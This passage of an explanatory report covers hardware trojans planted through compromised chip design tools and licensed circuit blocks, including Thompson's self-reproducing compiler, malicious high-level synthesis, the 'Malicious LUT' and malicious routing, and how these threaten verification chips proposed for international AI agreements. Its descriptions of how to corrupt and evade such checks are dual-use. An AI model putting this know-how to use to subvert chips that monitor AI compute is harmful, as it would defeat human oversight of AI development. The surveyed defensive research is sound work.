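# Compromised Chip Design Tools and Licensed Circuit Blocks: The Trusting-Trust Problem in Hardware

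## From source code to chip, and where trust enters

Engineers design a computer chip by writing source code that describes what its circuits should do. A chain of programs, called electronic design automation (EDA) tools or simply design tools, turns that code into a network of logic gates and then into a drawing that a factory can print on silicon. Most large designs also contain circuit blocks licensed from other firms. An audit of the designer's own source code therefore covers only part of what determines how the finished chip behaves. A compromised tool can add circuitry that appears nowhere in the source, and a licensed block can already contain hidden circuitry.

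Programmers call the software form of this problem "trusting trust", after *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), a published lecture by Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system. The hardware form is especially awkward when parties who distrust each other have to rely on the same chip. Two or more states would be in this position if they used a verification chip's reports or restrictions to check that all of them keep an agreement.

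### A two-bit counter, from specification to mask

*Mapping to cell libraries*, a page in the manual of the open-source design tool Yosys, uses the example of a circuit that counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again at 0. In ordinary language, its specification is that at each clock tick, the counter returns to 0 if its reset input is on, goes up by one if its enable input is on, and otherwise keeps its value.

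An engineer first rewrites the specification as register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what a digital circuit does in each clock cycle. In Verilog, a common RTL language, the counter takes twelve lines. The key lines set the count to 0 when reset is on and add one to it when enable is on. Anyone who has programmed a little can compare those lines with the specification and see that they agree.

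The next step is logic synthesis, in which a tool turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. *AutoEDA* (2025), a paper on automating design tools, describes how the tool does this. It translates the RTL into an intermediate form, for instance a graph of AND gates and inverters. It then simplifies the graph to shorten the paths that signals travel, and maps the result onto standard cells, the small ready-drawn gates that a factory offers. The library in the Yosys example has only five cells: a buffer, an inverter, a NAND gate, a NOR gate and a flip-flop, which stores one bit until the next tick.

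Write q1 and q0 for the counter's high and low bits, r for reset and e for enable. The gates have to compute

- next q0 = (not r) and (q0 xor e)
- next q1 = (not r) and (q1 xor (q0 and e))

where "xor" gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The low bit flips whenever the counter is enabled, and the high bit flips only if the low bit is already 1. Worked out by hand, one solution needs two flip-flops, eight NAND gates, three inverters and two NOR gates. A synthesis tool is free to find another. Either way the plus sign has gone. A patient reader could still recover the counter from fifteen cells and their wiring, but the netlist of a commercial chip can run to many millions of cells, and nobody reads it through.

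Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout, the geometric drawing that goes to the factory. *OpenLayout* (2026) divides this work into five steps:

- Floorplanning parcels out the area of the chip and fixes the positions of its pins.
- Power planning lays out the supply wiring.
- Placement gives every cell a location.
- Clock tree synthesis builds the network of buffers that brings the clock signal to all the flip-flops at nearly the same moment.
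- Routing draws the metal wires for the remaining signals.

The buffers in the clock network do not correspond to any line of the RTL. Uncompromised tools routinely add circuitry like this, so an extra gate in a layout is not suspicious in itself. The finished layout is a file of shapes, usually in GDSII format. A person can open it in a viewer but will see a dense pattern of rectangles. Identifying a counter from that pattern takes specialists with their own software.

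Students can now take a design through this whole sequence. *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (Pezzarossa, Schoeberl and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme at five European universities that mixes commercial and open-source tools. One open flow, OpenLane, links Yosys for synthesis to OpenROAD, Magic, Netgen and KLayout, which handle the layout and its checks. Even with open tools, students still depend on an outside process design kit, which is a package of cell libraries, memory blocks and design rules for one manufacturing process.

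The manufacturer uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates through which light prints each layer of the circuit onto a silicon wafer. Some designs need no masks of their own because they are loaded onto an FPGA, a chip whose logic its owner can set after manufacture with a configuration file called a bitstream. *Field Stripping a Weapons System* (Somlo, 2019) shows that both routes go through the same stages until the end, when place-and-route leads to either a mask or a bitstream. A bitstream is no easier to read than a layout, but the FPGA's owner can generate a new one and load it without going back to a factory.

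A chip design can also include ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other firms, such as the controller for a USB port. These blocks are called IP (intellectual property) cores. The seller may deliver a core as RTL, a netlist or a finished layout, so the buyer may never receive a human-readable version. Modern designs can contain tens or hundreds of these cores, according to *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components*, a survey of defences against tampered circuits.

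### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a deliberate hidden change to a circuit. It usually consists of a trigger, which activates it under some rare condition, and a payload, which does the harm. *TrojanLoC* (2025) sorts trojans by effect into four kinds: those that change what the circuit does, leak information, deny service or degrade performance. Ordinary testing misses trojans because the trigger condition is so rare. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* illustrates this with a 40-bit counter that sets off the trojan when it reaches zero, which takes about a trillion cycles. A chip that completes a billion cycles a second gets there in about twenty minutes, but simulation before manufacture is far slower, and a single test may cover ten million cycles. A trigger that waits for one particular 128-bit value is even harder to find, because testers could try only a tiny fraction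 of the possible values.

The term "hardware trojan" once referred to tampering at the factory. In *Trojans in Early Design Steps*, Polian, Becker and Regazzoni extend it to malicious changes that enter through a rogue employee, a licensed core or a design tool. They add that a trojan in the specification itself would be extremely hard to find, because everyone checks the later stages against it. When they wrote, they knew of no fully documented case of tampering at the factory. Much of what researchers know about trojans comes from ones they built themselves. These are good evidence that the attack can work, but they reveal little about how often anyone tries it.

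### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates a program's source code into the binary that a computer runs. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an older version of the compiler has to compile each new one. Thompson showed that a change to the compiler can persist from one version to the next without appearing in any source code.

Thompson built up to his compiler attack with two observations. The first is that a program can output its own source code and carry any amount of extra material with it. The second is that a compiler's binary can hold information that its source no longer contains. For example, to add a new symbol for the vertical tab character to the C compiler, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the source and compiles it. Once the new binary is installed, the programmer can replace the number in the source with the symbol, because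 the binary already translates that symbol to 11. Later versions of the compiler get the number from the binary alone.

The attack combines the two:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler that detects when it is translating the Unix login program. The compiler then inserts a back door, so that login accepts one extra password for any user. Anybody who reads the compiler's source at this point will spot the addition.
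2. The attacker adds more code, which detects when the compiler is translating its own source. In that case the compiler inserts both additions into the new copy.
3. The attacker compiles this altered source once and installs the resulting binary as the official compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, compiling clean compiler source produces a compromised compiler, which adds a back door to the login program even when the login source is clean. Auditors can read every line of both sources without finding any malicious code. Thompson added that he could have picked another program that handles programs, or even a processor's microcode, where he expected a well-placed bug to be "almost impossible to detect".

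Thompson credited the idea partly to a US Air Force critique of Multics, an operating system that let many users share one large computer. The June 1974 critique had already described a compiler that plants a back door in the operating system and preserves itself when it recompiles its own source.

Thompson also carried out the attack. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, a 2023 post on the programming blog research!rsc, published his original code and ran it in an emulator. The code dates from 1975 at the latest and is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. Given the same clean source, the uncorrupted compiler produces a new compiler of 10,724 bytes, while the corrupted one produces 12,918 bytes. Thompson had arranged for one group inside Bell Labs to copy the corrupted version. The group noticed that its compiler grew each time it compiled itself, and eventually stopped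 the corruption from passing to new compilers, by Thompson's account without working out the cause. The growth came from a bug in the attack's self-copying code, and reading the compiler's source would not have revealed the attack.

A trusting-trust attack can also spread through programs other than compilers. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an ordinary utility that never handles source code to carry a self-copying change through the build of a complete operating system. This matters for chips because a design flow contains many supporting programs that few people would think of as compilers.

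### Three ways for clean source to yield a dirty chip

Let S be the audited RTL and T the design tools as they run on some computer. The factory receives T(S). Auditing S does not establish whether T(S) behaves as S prescribes. A trojan can make T(S) agree with S on every input that anyone tries but depart from it when the trigger arrives. A chip can also be corrupted in other ways despite a clean audit, and a check that catches one kind of corruption can be useless against another.

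**A design tool can corrupt the designs it processes.** This is the counterpart of Thompson's login back door. The synthesis tool reads the twelve clean lines of the counter and writes out the right gates plus a few extra ones. Researchers have built working examples. The corruption does not copy itself, so an honest copy of the same tool produces a clean netlist from the same source, and comparing the source with the corrupted netlist can reveal the extra gates. The software attack can still lead to this one if a vendor's engineers write honest source for a design tool but build it with a compromised compiler.

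**A block that is corrupt on arrival.** Here every tool may be honest. The tools carry the trojan faithfully from the licensed core into the netlist and the layout, and a comparison of the netlist with the source turns up no difference, because the trojan was in the source from the start. The remedy would be to read the core, and often the buyer can't. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, notes that contracts may forbid designers to see the details of the cores they use. (The dissertation's main subject is a way to expose Thompson's attack by rebuilding a suspect compiler through a second, independent one.)

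A corrupted processor could pass its corruption to the next processor by interfering with the design tools that run on it. The new processor would also contain the circuitry that interferes with design tools, so it could corrupt its successor in the same way. The new processor's RTL, the tools' source code, and even the tools' binaries could all be clean, and the chip would still be corrupted. Only this case repeats Thompson's second step, in which the corruption reproduces.

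Wheeler judged the loop far less likely than the software attack. Thompson's compiler worked on source code and could search for a recognisable line of text. A trojan in a processor would have to detect, from elementary operations on numbers, that a synthesis tool is running, and then identify which numbers represent the part of the next chip it needs to alter. An attacker with the skill to build one usually has easier options. Even so, Wheeler singled out integrated circuits as the kind of hardware most exposed to the attack, because they are complex, hard to analyse once made, and designed by people who work with abstractions and seldom look at the physical result.

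The loop can be closed, and Gabriel Somlo of Carnegie Mellon University has done it for benign reasons. *A Trustworthy, Free (Libre), Linux Capable, Self-Hosting 64bit RISC-V Computer* (2019) describes Somlo's aim of making a computer that can run all the tools needed to build its software and hardware, so that its owner can trace all its behaviour to source code that anyone may read. *Self-Hosting (Almost) All The Way Down* presents such a machine, a processor on an FPGA that can run Yosys and its companion tools and therefore rebuild its own bitstream, though slowly. The first bitstream has to come from another computer.

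For now, the loop looks like a poor choice for an attacker who can corrupt a tool or a core directly. It would become more attractive if defenders got good at detecting corrupted tools and cores. The loop also affects the trusted base, which is everything that must be uncompromised and correct for a check's result to hold. If the loop is a realistic possibility, the trusted base includes the computer that runs the checker.

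### What a verification chip would do

An agreement on AI might cap the computing power used to train a single model, or require certain tests before a developer deploys one widely. Much of the evidence of compliance could come from the AI chips themselves, or from devices beside them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes chips that attest to their own location, which a verifier can test by timing their replies to servers in known places. It also describes a secure processor that sits next to an AI chip and saves snapshots of the chip's memory, or controls which other chips it can exchange data with. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers AI chips that log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and devices that both sides have vetted, placed on the network links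 between chips. All of this is still proposals and early research.

The two states would have different reasons to worry about such a chip. The inspecting state would worry about false reports. A trojan could make a forbidden training run look like permitted work, or leak the secret key with which the chip signs its location, so that a chip in one country could pose as a chip in another. The inspected state would worry that the chip might leak the models, data and code that the agreement was supposed to keep private, or shut down a data centre on a rival's command. Each state therefore has a motive to plant a trojan and grounds to suspect the other of having planted one, and a chip that satisfies only one of them is of little use for an agreement. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe security challenges for verification features inside AI chips. Changing supplier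 may not help either state much, since according to Polian and colleagues, three major vendors divide the market for design tools, with many small specialists around them.

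## What a malicious design tool can insert

*Circuit CAD Tools as a Security Threat* (Roy, Koushanfar and Markov, 2008) gave an early demonstration of two ways to plant trojans. ("CAD", for computer-aided design, covers the same tools as EDA.) An attacker can alter the design tool itself or the scripts that run it. Altering the scripts works even on a commercial tool whose code the attacker cannot change. A script can edit the Verilog just before synthesis or the netlist just after. Roy and colleagues thought editing the Verilog was easier, because it is plain text and synthesis then blends the addition into the surrounding gates. Every later tool optimises and places the trojan like any other part of the design.

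The altered tool or script must first find something worth corrupting. Cryptographic circuits are easy to find because they contain well-known constants, fixed rearrangements of bits, and substitution tables small enough for a program to recognise by trying every input. Small changes to these circuits can do a lot of damage. For example, altering one digit of a constant in a simple random-number generator can make the output repeat ten times sooner.

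A hidden counter, like the 40-bit one described earlier, can keep the trojan inactive during testing. Roy and colleagues estimated that a delay of several hours to several weeks would outlast even very rigorous factory tests. Such a delay would also defeat bounded model checking, which examines everything a circuit can do but only within a small, fixed number of clock cycles. The attacker can also insert the trojan before another tool generates the factory's test patterns, so that those patterns test the trojan's gates for manufacturing defects like any other part of the circuit.

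Following Thompson, Roy and colleagues also point out that anyone can alter the published code of an open-source tool, build it, and swap the result for the binary at one particular site. Their paper is two pages long and reports no measurements, so it shows that the attack is possible but gives little evidence of how difficult it is. The paper also doesn't discuss comparing the finished netlist with the source, which would catch a script that edits the netlist. This comparison would catch a script that edits the Verilog only if the checker reads the audited file from the auditor's own records. If the checker reads the edited copy that the synthesis tool read, the netlist will match it.

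As a countermeasure, Roy and colleagues proposed adding a small checking circuit to the chip. It would monitor a key statistic, such as the randomness of a random number generator's output, and shut the chip down if the statistic looked wrong. Designers would have to build the checking circuit with different tools. They conceded that this might only slow a resourceful attacker.

### Two kinds of attacker

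*CAD-Base* (Basu, Saeed and colleagues, 2019) is the most complete study of the problem and examines what a malicious tool could do at each stage of the design flow. It considers two attackers. The first is a tool vendor with a commercial motive. The big vendors also sell circuit blocks, so they compete with some of their customers. A vendor that made a customer's chip fail outright would soon lose everyone's trust, but one that made it a little slow or unreliable might get away with it. The second attacker is a government that uses national-interest arguments to force a domestic vendor to ship altered tools to chip designers abroad. This attacker would want a back door, and it matters most for a verification chip.

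A malicious tool handles many designs and needs a way to select which ones to corrupt. Basu and colleagues describe two. Vendors' engineers often leave undocumented debugging features in the tools they ship, and an accomplice inside the design house could switch on a malicious one without changing any script. Without an accomplice, the tool would have to identify its target, for instance by searching the design for the repeated rounds of a standard cipher. The study does not cover malware or compromised operating systems that tamper with an innocent vendor's tools.

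Searching the tools' source code for such a feature is a large job. Yosys has about 820,000 lines of code by the study's count, and commercial vendors keep their source code secret.

### High-level synthesis

Some teams write a program in C or a similar language and use a high-level synthesis tool to translate it into RTL. The tool chooses the clock cycle for each operation and the adder or multiplier that performs it. The RTL can be orders of magnitude longer than the program, so few people could read it and tell whether the two match.

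A malicious tool can use this freedom over scheduling to hide its additions. In an example from Basu and colleagues, a digital filter with two adders and two multipliers runs in seven steps, and in five of them only one of the four units is in use. A malicious tool can use the idle units for a hidden calculation and, once the trigger arrives, overwrite the filter's output with the result. The clean circuit already contains the arithmetic units, so the trojan adds only a few registers and some control logic. The circuit also takes no longer to run.

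To test the idea, the researchers altered Bambu, an open-source high-level synthesis tool, and ran it on C programs from two standard benchmark collections. For each program, they computed the correct answers to 20 random inputs in software and confirmed that the clean circuit reproduced them. They then generated a version with a trojan triggered by a set sequence of inputs. The circuit's results and speed were unchanged until that sequence arrived, after which it gave plausible but wrong answers. The trojans increased circuit area, excluding memory, by less than 5% on average and 13% at most.

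Another experiment targeted AES-192, the version of the standard AES cipher with a 192-bit key, which scrambles data in 12 rounds. The altered tool produced a controller whose round counter, when triggered, went up by two instead of one, so the circuit ran only 6 rounds. Published attacks can recover the key when AES-192 runs 8 rounds or fewer. The change added less than 2% to the area.

The usual check after logic synthesis would miss both trojans because it compares the gates with the RTL, which already contains the trojans. A proof that the RTL matches the original C program would catch them. Basu and colleagues considered such proofs poorly established, and designers mostly rely on simulation, which will not activate a rare trigger by chance. Some high-level synthesis tools can compare traces of the software and the hardware, but a compromised tool could corrupt that comparison too.

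*Black-Hat High-Level Synthesis* (Pilato, Basu and colleagues, 2018) had already described three attacks using an altered Bambu, the first two of which leave every answer correct. The first inserts empty steps into a circuit's schedule after the circuit has run 65,536 times. Adding 16 such steps slowed a Fourier transform circuit by up to 17% and increased its area by less than 1%. The second wastes power by making idle units perform useless calculations. Altering only four units in each circuit raised the power consumption of a mobile telephony benchmark by more than 20% and added less than 3% to its area. The third cuts the number of rounds in a cryptographic circuit, as in the AES-192 experiment. It reduced the hash function SHA-256 from 64 rounds to 18 and AES-128 from 10 to 7, again adding less than 3% to the area, mostly for the trigger.

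Proving that the RTL matches the C program would not stop the attacks on speed and power. High-level synthesis legitimately changes when things happen, so checkers built for it ignore timing and compare only the results. A code coverage report, which shows which lines of RTL the tests have exercised, would flag an empty step that never runs in normal use. Pilato and colleagues therefore built a variant that passes through the empty step once on every run and repeats it when triggered. This keeps the step from being flagged but adds one clock cycle to each run. A proof that covers every sequence of inputs would in principle catch the cipher attack, because it would also cover the trigger, but there is no practical tool to produce one.

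Three of the black-hat paper's four authors also worked on *CAD-Base*, but the two papers differ on how much help the attacker needs. In the earlier black-hat paper, a colluding designer has to mark the round counter for the tool. Pilato and colleagues thought a tool might find the counter unaided, but that an accomplice would make this much easier. *CAD-Base* rates high-level synthesis attacks as practical without an accomplice. This assumes that the tool can recognise its target, which the paper's account of the AES-192 experiment does not show.

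The designers of a verification chip could remove the high-level synthesis tool from the trusted base by writing the RTL by hand. They would still have to trust any such tool that a seller used to make a block they license.

### Logic synthesis

A logic synthesis tool receives the RTL and a cell library and could add arbitrary gates to the netlist it produces. Basu and colleagues rate this attack as easy to notice because commercial design flows already run an equivalence checker on the netlist, and extra behaviour shows up as a mismatch with the RTL. The attack is harder to notice if the RTL leaves some behaviour unspecified or if the checker is also compromised.

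### Placement and routing

The place-and-route tool produces the layout from the checked netlist, the designer's constraints and the physical data for the cells. Basu and colleagues found a gap in the checks at this point. The tool saves its work in a database and exports two netlists from it. Netlist 1 goes to the programs that check timing, power and logical equivalence. Netlist 2 goes with the layout file, and a program confirms that the two match. Everyone assumes that the two netlists describe the same circuit, and no step in the flow compares them. A malicious tool could export a clean Netlist 1 for the checks and put its changes in Netlist 2 and the layout.

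The study tried two physical faults that a tool might hide this way. The first is interference between wires, which a tool can cause by placing artificial obstacles that force the wires close together. In all eight designs tested, the obstacles raised the number of wire pairs above a standard interference threshold. The second fault is a power shortage in part of the chip. Removing 38 pairs of vertical connections from the supply wiring of an ARM Cortex-M0, a small commercial processor, produced clear regions of low voltage. Sign-off tools, which make the last checks before a design goes to the factory, would normally catch either fault, so the attack depends on giving them the clean netlist.

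Basu and colleagues had no access to the source code of Cadence Encounter, the commercial place-and-route tool, so they used a script in place of a malicious version when they tested the obstacles. They showed that the faults are easy to create, but they did not demonstrate an altered tool carrying two different netlists through a commercial sign-off, which the scheme requires.

The most serious possibility is that the tool inserts a working trojan into Netlist 2. It would first have to reconstruct from the gates how the circuit moves from one state to the next, but equivalence checkers already contain code for that. *CAD-Base* rates the impact as high but reports no experiment. A year earlier, Pilato and colleagues had judged it difficult to insert trojans through layout tools. The attacker has to fit the addition into the empty space on the chip, work out from the layout which signals could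 serve as a trigger, and guess which tests the finished chip will undergo. The actual risk probably lies between what the two papers suggest. A tool that plans the whole layout can make room for a few gates and has the netlist, so it has an advantage over an intruder who gets only the finished layout. It still has to find a useful signal among millions of cells, after synthesis has discarded much of the source's structure.

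Basu and colleagues would close the gap by recovering a netlist from the layout file and comparing it with Netlist 1. They say that no software exists to do the recovery, but this seems too pessimistic. Programs that compare layouts with netlists first extract the connections from the layout, and the open-source tools Magic and Netgen together do both steps. A design house could export a netlist, prove it equivalent to the RTL, and give the same file to the program that checks the layout. A trojan present only in the layout would then show up as a mismatch, if the checking programs were uncompromised and the cell library accurate.

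### Timing and test tools

The remaining tools in the flow measure the design or decide how to test it. They do not write any part of it, so a malicious one can only help a fault introduced elsewhere go unnoticed.

A static timing analysis tool adds up the delays along each path through the circuit, using a library that lists how quickly each type of gate switches. Another program uses the results to choose which paths the factory should test for small delays. Basu and colleagues could not modify the commercial tool PrimeTime, so they gave it a false library in which two types of gate switched several times faster than they really do. The factory tests generated from its results then let more faulty chips through. No later step in the design flow repeats the timing analysis, so nobody would notice the error directly, although a second timing tool with a clean library would give different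 figures.

Test-pattern generators choose the inputs that the factory applies to each finished chip to look for defects. Here the study did alter the tool itself, an open-source program called Atalanta, to make it skip some possible faults. The share of faults that its patterns could detect fell by at most 1.17 percentage points, and by even less when the tool skipped only the rarely active spots where a trojan would fit best. A dishonest factory that knew which spots the tests ignored could build a trojan there, but it would need to conspire with whoever altered the tool.

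The last tool studied helps engineers debug the first chips back from the factory. A chip can record only a few of its internal signals, so the tool chooses the ones that let engineers reconstruct the most of the rest. When a malicious version replaced 2 of the 32 chosen signals with poorer ones, the amount engineers could reconstruct fell by at most 3.8%, too little to arouse suspicion.

### The ratings

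Basu and colleagues call an attack practical if it is easy to launch without an accomplice, and stealthy if it is hard to detect. The table below gives their ratings for the tools discussed so far. The last column lists checks that could expose each attack, including some that commercial flows do not normally run.

| Stage | Practical | Stealthy | Impact | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
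| High-level synthesis | High | Yes | High | A proof that the RTL matches the C program (misses changes to speed and power) |
| Logic synthesis | High | No | Low | The routine comparison of netlist and RTL |
| Place and route | High | Yes | High | Checking the layout against the same netlist that passed the equivalence check |
| Timing analysis | Low | Yes | Medium | A second timing tool with its own library |
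| Debugging of first chips | Low | Yes | Low | A second signal-selection tool |
| Factory test patterns | Low | Yes | Low | A second program that measures what the patterns detect |

The evidence for the practicality ratings is uneven. Researchers altered a real high-level synthesis tool and a real test-pattern tool. For place-and-route and timing, they imitated a malicious tool from outside, using scripts and false data. The "high" rating for place-and-route is therefore a reasonable inference, while the "high" rating for high-level synthesis is an experimental result.

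The attacks described as stealthy are stealthy when companies run their usual design flow. Most would be much riskier for the attacker if the designer ran a second tool from another vendor, and Basu and colleagues themselves recommend buying design tools from one vendor and checking tools from another. They worry that the designer will not know which tool to believe when the two disagree. This is less of a problem for a verification chip, since a disagreement is reason enough to delay the factory order while people investigate. A harder problem is that uncompromised tools also disagree slightly, because timing tools use different approximations and signal-selection tools make different choices. An attacker who keeps the change as small as the ones in these experiments could hide it within that normal variation. Equivalence checks avoid this weakness because whether two circuits behave identically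 has a yes-or-no answer.

The added area also gives defenders little evidence of a trojan. An extra 5% is noticeable only in comparison with a clean version of the same circuit, and the designer has only the version the malicious tool made. The test circuits were also small. The Cortex-M0 has about 23,000 gates, not counting its storage elements, and a trojan of fixed size takes up a smaller share of a bigger chip.

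### A lookup table that changes at the last step

FPGAs seem safer in one respect, because the owner can replace a corrupted bitstream. But the tools that produce the bitstream are as complex as those for other chips, and the last step is harder to inspect.

An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables. A table with four inputs has 16 memory cells, one for each combination of inputs from 0000 to 1111, and it outputs the value in the cell that the inputs select. The bitstream fills in the cells, so it can make the table behave like any gate or small group of gates with up to four inputs.

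In *Malicious LUT* (2016), Krieg, Wolf and Jantsch turned this structure into a trojan. Clifford Wolf also wrote Yosys. The three researchers connected all four inputs of a lookup table (LUT) to the same signal, so the inputs are always all 0 or all 1 and the circuit only reads the cells for 0000 and 1111. The other 14 cells have no effect on the circuit and can carry a hidden message.

The attack needs two compromised tools, or two compromised parts of one tool chain. The synthesis tool adds the special table to the design with the correct values in its two live cells, so the circuit does what its source specifies. The place-and-route tool later identifies the table by its tied inputs and the pattern in its 14 spare cells, and flips one or both live cells as it writes the bitstream.

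Suppose the signal means "this instruction needs administrator rights". A table with 0 in cell 0000 and 1 in cell 1111 passes the signal on unchanged. If the place-and-route tool flips cell 1111 to 0, the output is always 0 and the processor lets anybody run the instruction. EEJournal's account of the work, *3 Tales of Hardware Hacking*, describes a very similar example from the researchers, in which one protected instruction gets past the processor's check.

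An ordinary trojan violates the specification from the start, so exhaustive testing or a complete proof would expose it, however rare its trigger. The circuit of Krieg and colleagues meets the specification until the place-and-route tool writes the bitstream, and an equivalence checker that compares the netlist with the source will correctly report that they match. In the bitstream the trojan is permanently on, with no trigger, so a test on the configured FPGA would reveal it if anyone thought to try the forbidden instruction.

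Programs that search a netlist for suspicious, rarely used logic might detect a crude version, since tying four inputs together is unusual. Krieg and colleagues showed how to work the table into the circuit's normal function so that it appears to be in regular use. EEJournal questioned whether an automated tool could do this, because it takes some understanding of the particular design.

The article points out other weaknesses in the attack. The synthesis tool adds the table only to the copy of the design in the computer's memory and never writes it to a file. A designer who saves the netlist, closes the tools and starts again from the saved file would therefore remove the trojan. An attacker could store the table in the file instead, but a simple search for hand-specified lookup tables that no designer had added would then find it. Both precautions take little effort and are worth taking,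 but each works only if the attacker has not planned for it. EEJournal concluded that the only sure remedy was to compare the design with the bitstream.

### Proofs about the bitstream

Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner (2019) made that comparison three years later in *Proof-Carrying Hardware Versus the Stealthy Malicious LUT Hardware Trojan*. Working with the iCE40, a family of small FPGAs made by Lattice, they caught the attack with a method that attaches a mathematical proof to the bitstream.

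Proof-carrying hardware involves a producer, who supplies a circuit, and a consumer, who will load it onto an FPGA but does not trust the producer or the producer's tools. Wiersema (2021), in *Guaranteeing Properties of Reconfigurable Hardware Circuits with Proof-Carrying Hardware*, sets out how it works. In the simplest case the property to prove is that the circuit matches its specification:

1. The producer recovers the circuit from the finished bitstream and joins it to the specification in one larger test circuit. Both halves receive the same inputs, and a single output becomes 1 if they ever disagree.
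2. A solver searches for an input that makes this output 1. If no such input exists, it records the chain of reasoning that rules one out.
3. The consumer receives the bitstream and the recorded proof, recovers the circuit independently, and builds the same test circuit from it and from the agreed specification.
4. A small program confirms that the proof is valid and applies to this test circuit. If it does not, the consumer refuses to load the bitstream.

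Finding the proof may take a great deal of computing, but checking it takes much less. The consumer has to trust the specification, the programs that recover the circuit from the bitstream and build the test circuit, the proof checker, and the computer they run on, but not the synthesis tool, the place-and-route tool or the solver. The Malicious LUT fails the check because the recovered circuit includes the flipped cell. In the first two steps, the solver would show an innocent producer an input for which the two halves of the test circuit give different outputs, and the producer could conclude that the tools were infected.

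Wiersema explains the choice of the bitstream by analogy with software, where the original method proves properties of the code that runs. No tool transforms the design after the bitstream, so a proof at that level leaves the fewest tools to trust.

Ahmed, Wiersema and Platzner then found a way around their own defence. In *Malicious Routing* (2021), they hid a trojan that is present in the bitstream but disconnected. An FPGA's wires meet at programmable switches, and during place-and-route the malicious tool leaves open the switch that would join the trojan to the FPGA's inputs or outputs. The disconnected trojan cannot affect what the design does, so a proof of equivalence succeeds and is correct for the file the consumer examined. The switch closes only while the FPGA is being programmed, and the trojan then works without any trigger.

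The new attack works because the bitstream still has to be loaded into the device after the supposedly final step, and the loading software can change it on the way. The attacker now has to control that software as well, which belongs to the consumer. A possible remedy is for the consumer to sign the bitstream after checking it and to use an FPGA that refuses any file without a valid signature. Closing the switch would alter the file and invalidate the signature. The FPGA's signature check and the secrecy of the signing key would then become part of the trusted base.

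### Unpublished bitstream formats

The last few paragraphs apply only if someone other than the manufacturer can read a bitstream. For most of the history of FPGAs, nobody else could. A bitstream is a string of bits, each of which sets a cell of a lookup table, opens or closes a switch, or configures some other part, and manufacturers do not publish which bit does what. Wiersema quotes a statement by Xilinx, one of the largest manufacturers, that manufacturers have no tools to recover a netlist from a bitstream. Without the format, a buyer cannot recover the circuit to compare it with the source, and only the vendor's own program, which is the one under suspicion, can describe the contents.

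Wiersema considered ways around this. Proving properties of the RTL or the netlist instead would put the vendor's remaining tools, where the Malicious LUT operates, back in the trusted base. Reverse engineering the format gives access to real bitstreams, but it must be redone for each device family, may be illegal in some countries, and could yield an incomplete description. The vendor can also change the format at any time. Wiersema regarded a proof based on such a description as valid only to the best of the researchers' knowledge.

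The dissertation therefore used a virtual FPGA, a circuit that is loaded onto a real FPGA and behaves like a simpler one with a published bitstream format. The design under test runs on the virtual FPGA, so anyone can inspect its bitstream. Published estimates of the overhead in area and speed range from 40 to 100 times. The vendor's tools must still be trusted, because they also build the virtual FPGA. Wiersema argues that an attack through these tools would be difficult, because they lay out a blank virtual device with no information about where a future design will put its sensitive signals. The overhead might be acceptable for a verification chip that processes little data, but it would be far too high for an AI chip.

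Outsiders have documented several real bitstream formats. Project IceStorm, by Wolf and Mathias Lasser, covers the Lattice iCE40, and Project X-Ray covers Xilinx's much larger 7-series family. In *Approaches for FPGA Design Assurance*, Cahill, Hutchings and Goeders (2021) used the iCE40 documentation to turn bitstreams back into netlists and compare them with the source. They wrote that this work would not have been feasible five years earlier.

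Cahill and colleagues had difficulty comparing circuits even in a format they could read. A recovered netlist lacks the engineers' signal names, which commercial equivalence checkers use to decide which parts of two circuits to compare. Ordinary optimisation also causes problems. When the design tools removed a single flip-flop from a 32-bit counter that only blinked a light, Cadence Conformal, a leading checker, could no longer match the result to the source. They got comparisons to work by first optimising the design with open-source synthesis tools and by using a checker made for FPGAs. The largest designs had a couple of thousand lookup tables, and some runs took more than 24 hours.

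A later project from the same university compares the structure of two circuits instead of proving that differently built circuits behave alike. *Assuring Netlist-to-Bitstream Equivalence using Physical Netlist Generation and Structural Comparison* (McKendrick, Faulkner and Goeders, 2023) describes software for the Xilinx 7-series. The software starts with the netlist that synthesis produces and applies the same harmless changes that the place-and-route tool makes, such as merging two small lookup tables into one large one, or swapping a table's inputs and reordering its cells to compensate. The result should have exactly the same parts and connections as the netlist recovered from the bitstream, and a program can check that far more quickly than it can prove equivalence.

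One of these harmless changes is relevant to the Malicious LUT. Xilinx's place-and-route tool sometimes sends a signal through a spare lookup table because the route is convenient, and fills in the table so that the signal comes out unchanged. It is therefore normal for a finished design to contain a table that does nothing, and a checker has to read the table's cells to tell whether it really does nothing.

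The software identifies the place-and-route tool's changes from a file that the same tool exports. As long as each change preserves what the circuit does, a false entry in the file can only produce a mismatch. The user still has to trust the outsiders' description of the bitstream format. The comparison also begins with the netlist, so the synthesis step needs its own check. McKendrick and colleagues knew of no tool in 2023 that could easily compare RTL with a bitstream.

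Their method may also detect disconnected trojans, although they did not design it to. A proof of equivalence misses these trojans because they have no effect on the outputs. The method compares parts, so it should find lookup tables in the bitstream that correspond to nothing in the netlist, whether or not they are connected, and might expose malicious routing before the FPGA is programmed. The published tests injected hundreds of changes into recovered netlists to see whether the software would detect them. A natural next experiment would be to test the software on a bitstream made by malicious routing.

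## How design tools can be compromised, including AI code generators

A vendor could deliberately corrupt its own design tool, or an employee could do it without the company's knowledge. An outsider could tamper with other software that the tool depends on, or break into the computer that runs it. Precautions that stop one of these attackers may not stop another. For example, a digital signature lets customers detect whether someone replaced the tool during download, but it doesn't protect them from a dishonest vendor, who can sign the corrupted version.

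### Vendors and insiders

A dishonest vendor can compromise a design tool most easily, because it holds the source code and the signing keys and knows its customers. It could send an altered copy to one customer and clean copies to the rest. Both attackers that Basu and colleagues describe, the commercial vendor and the government, would work this way.

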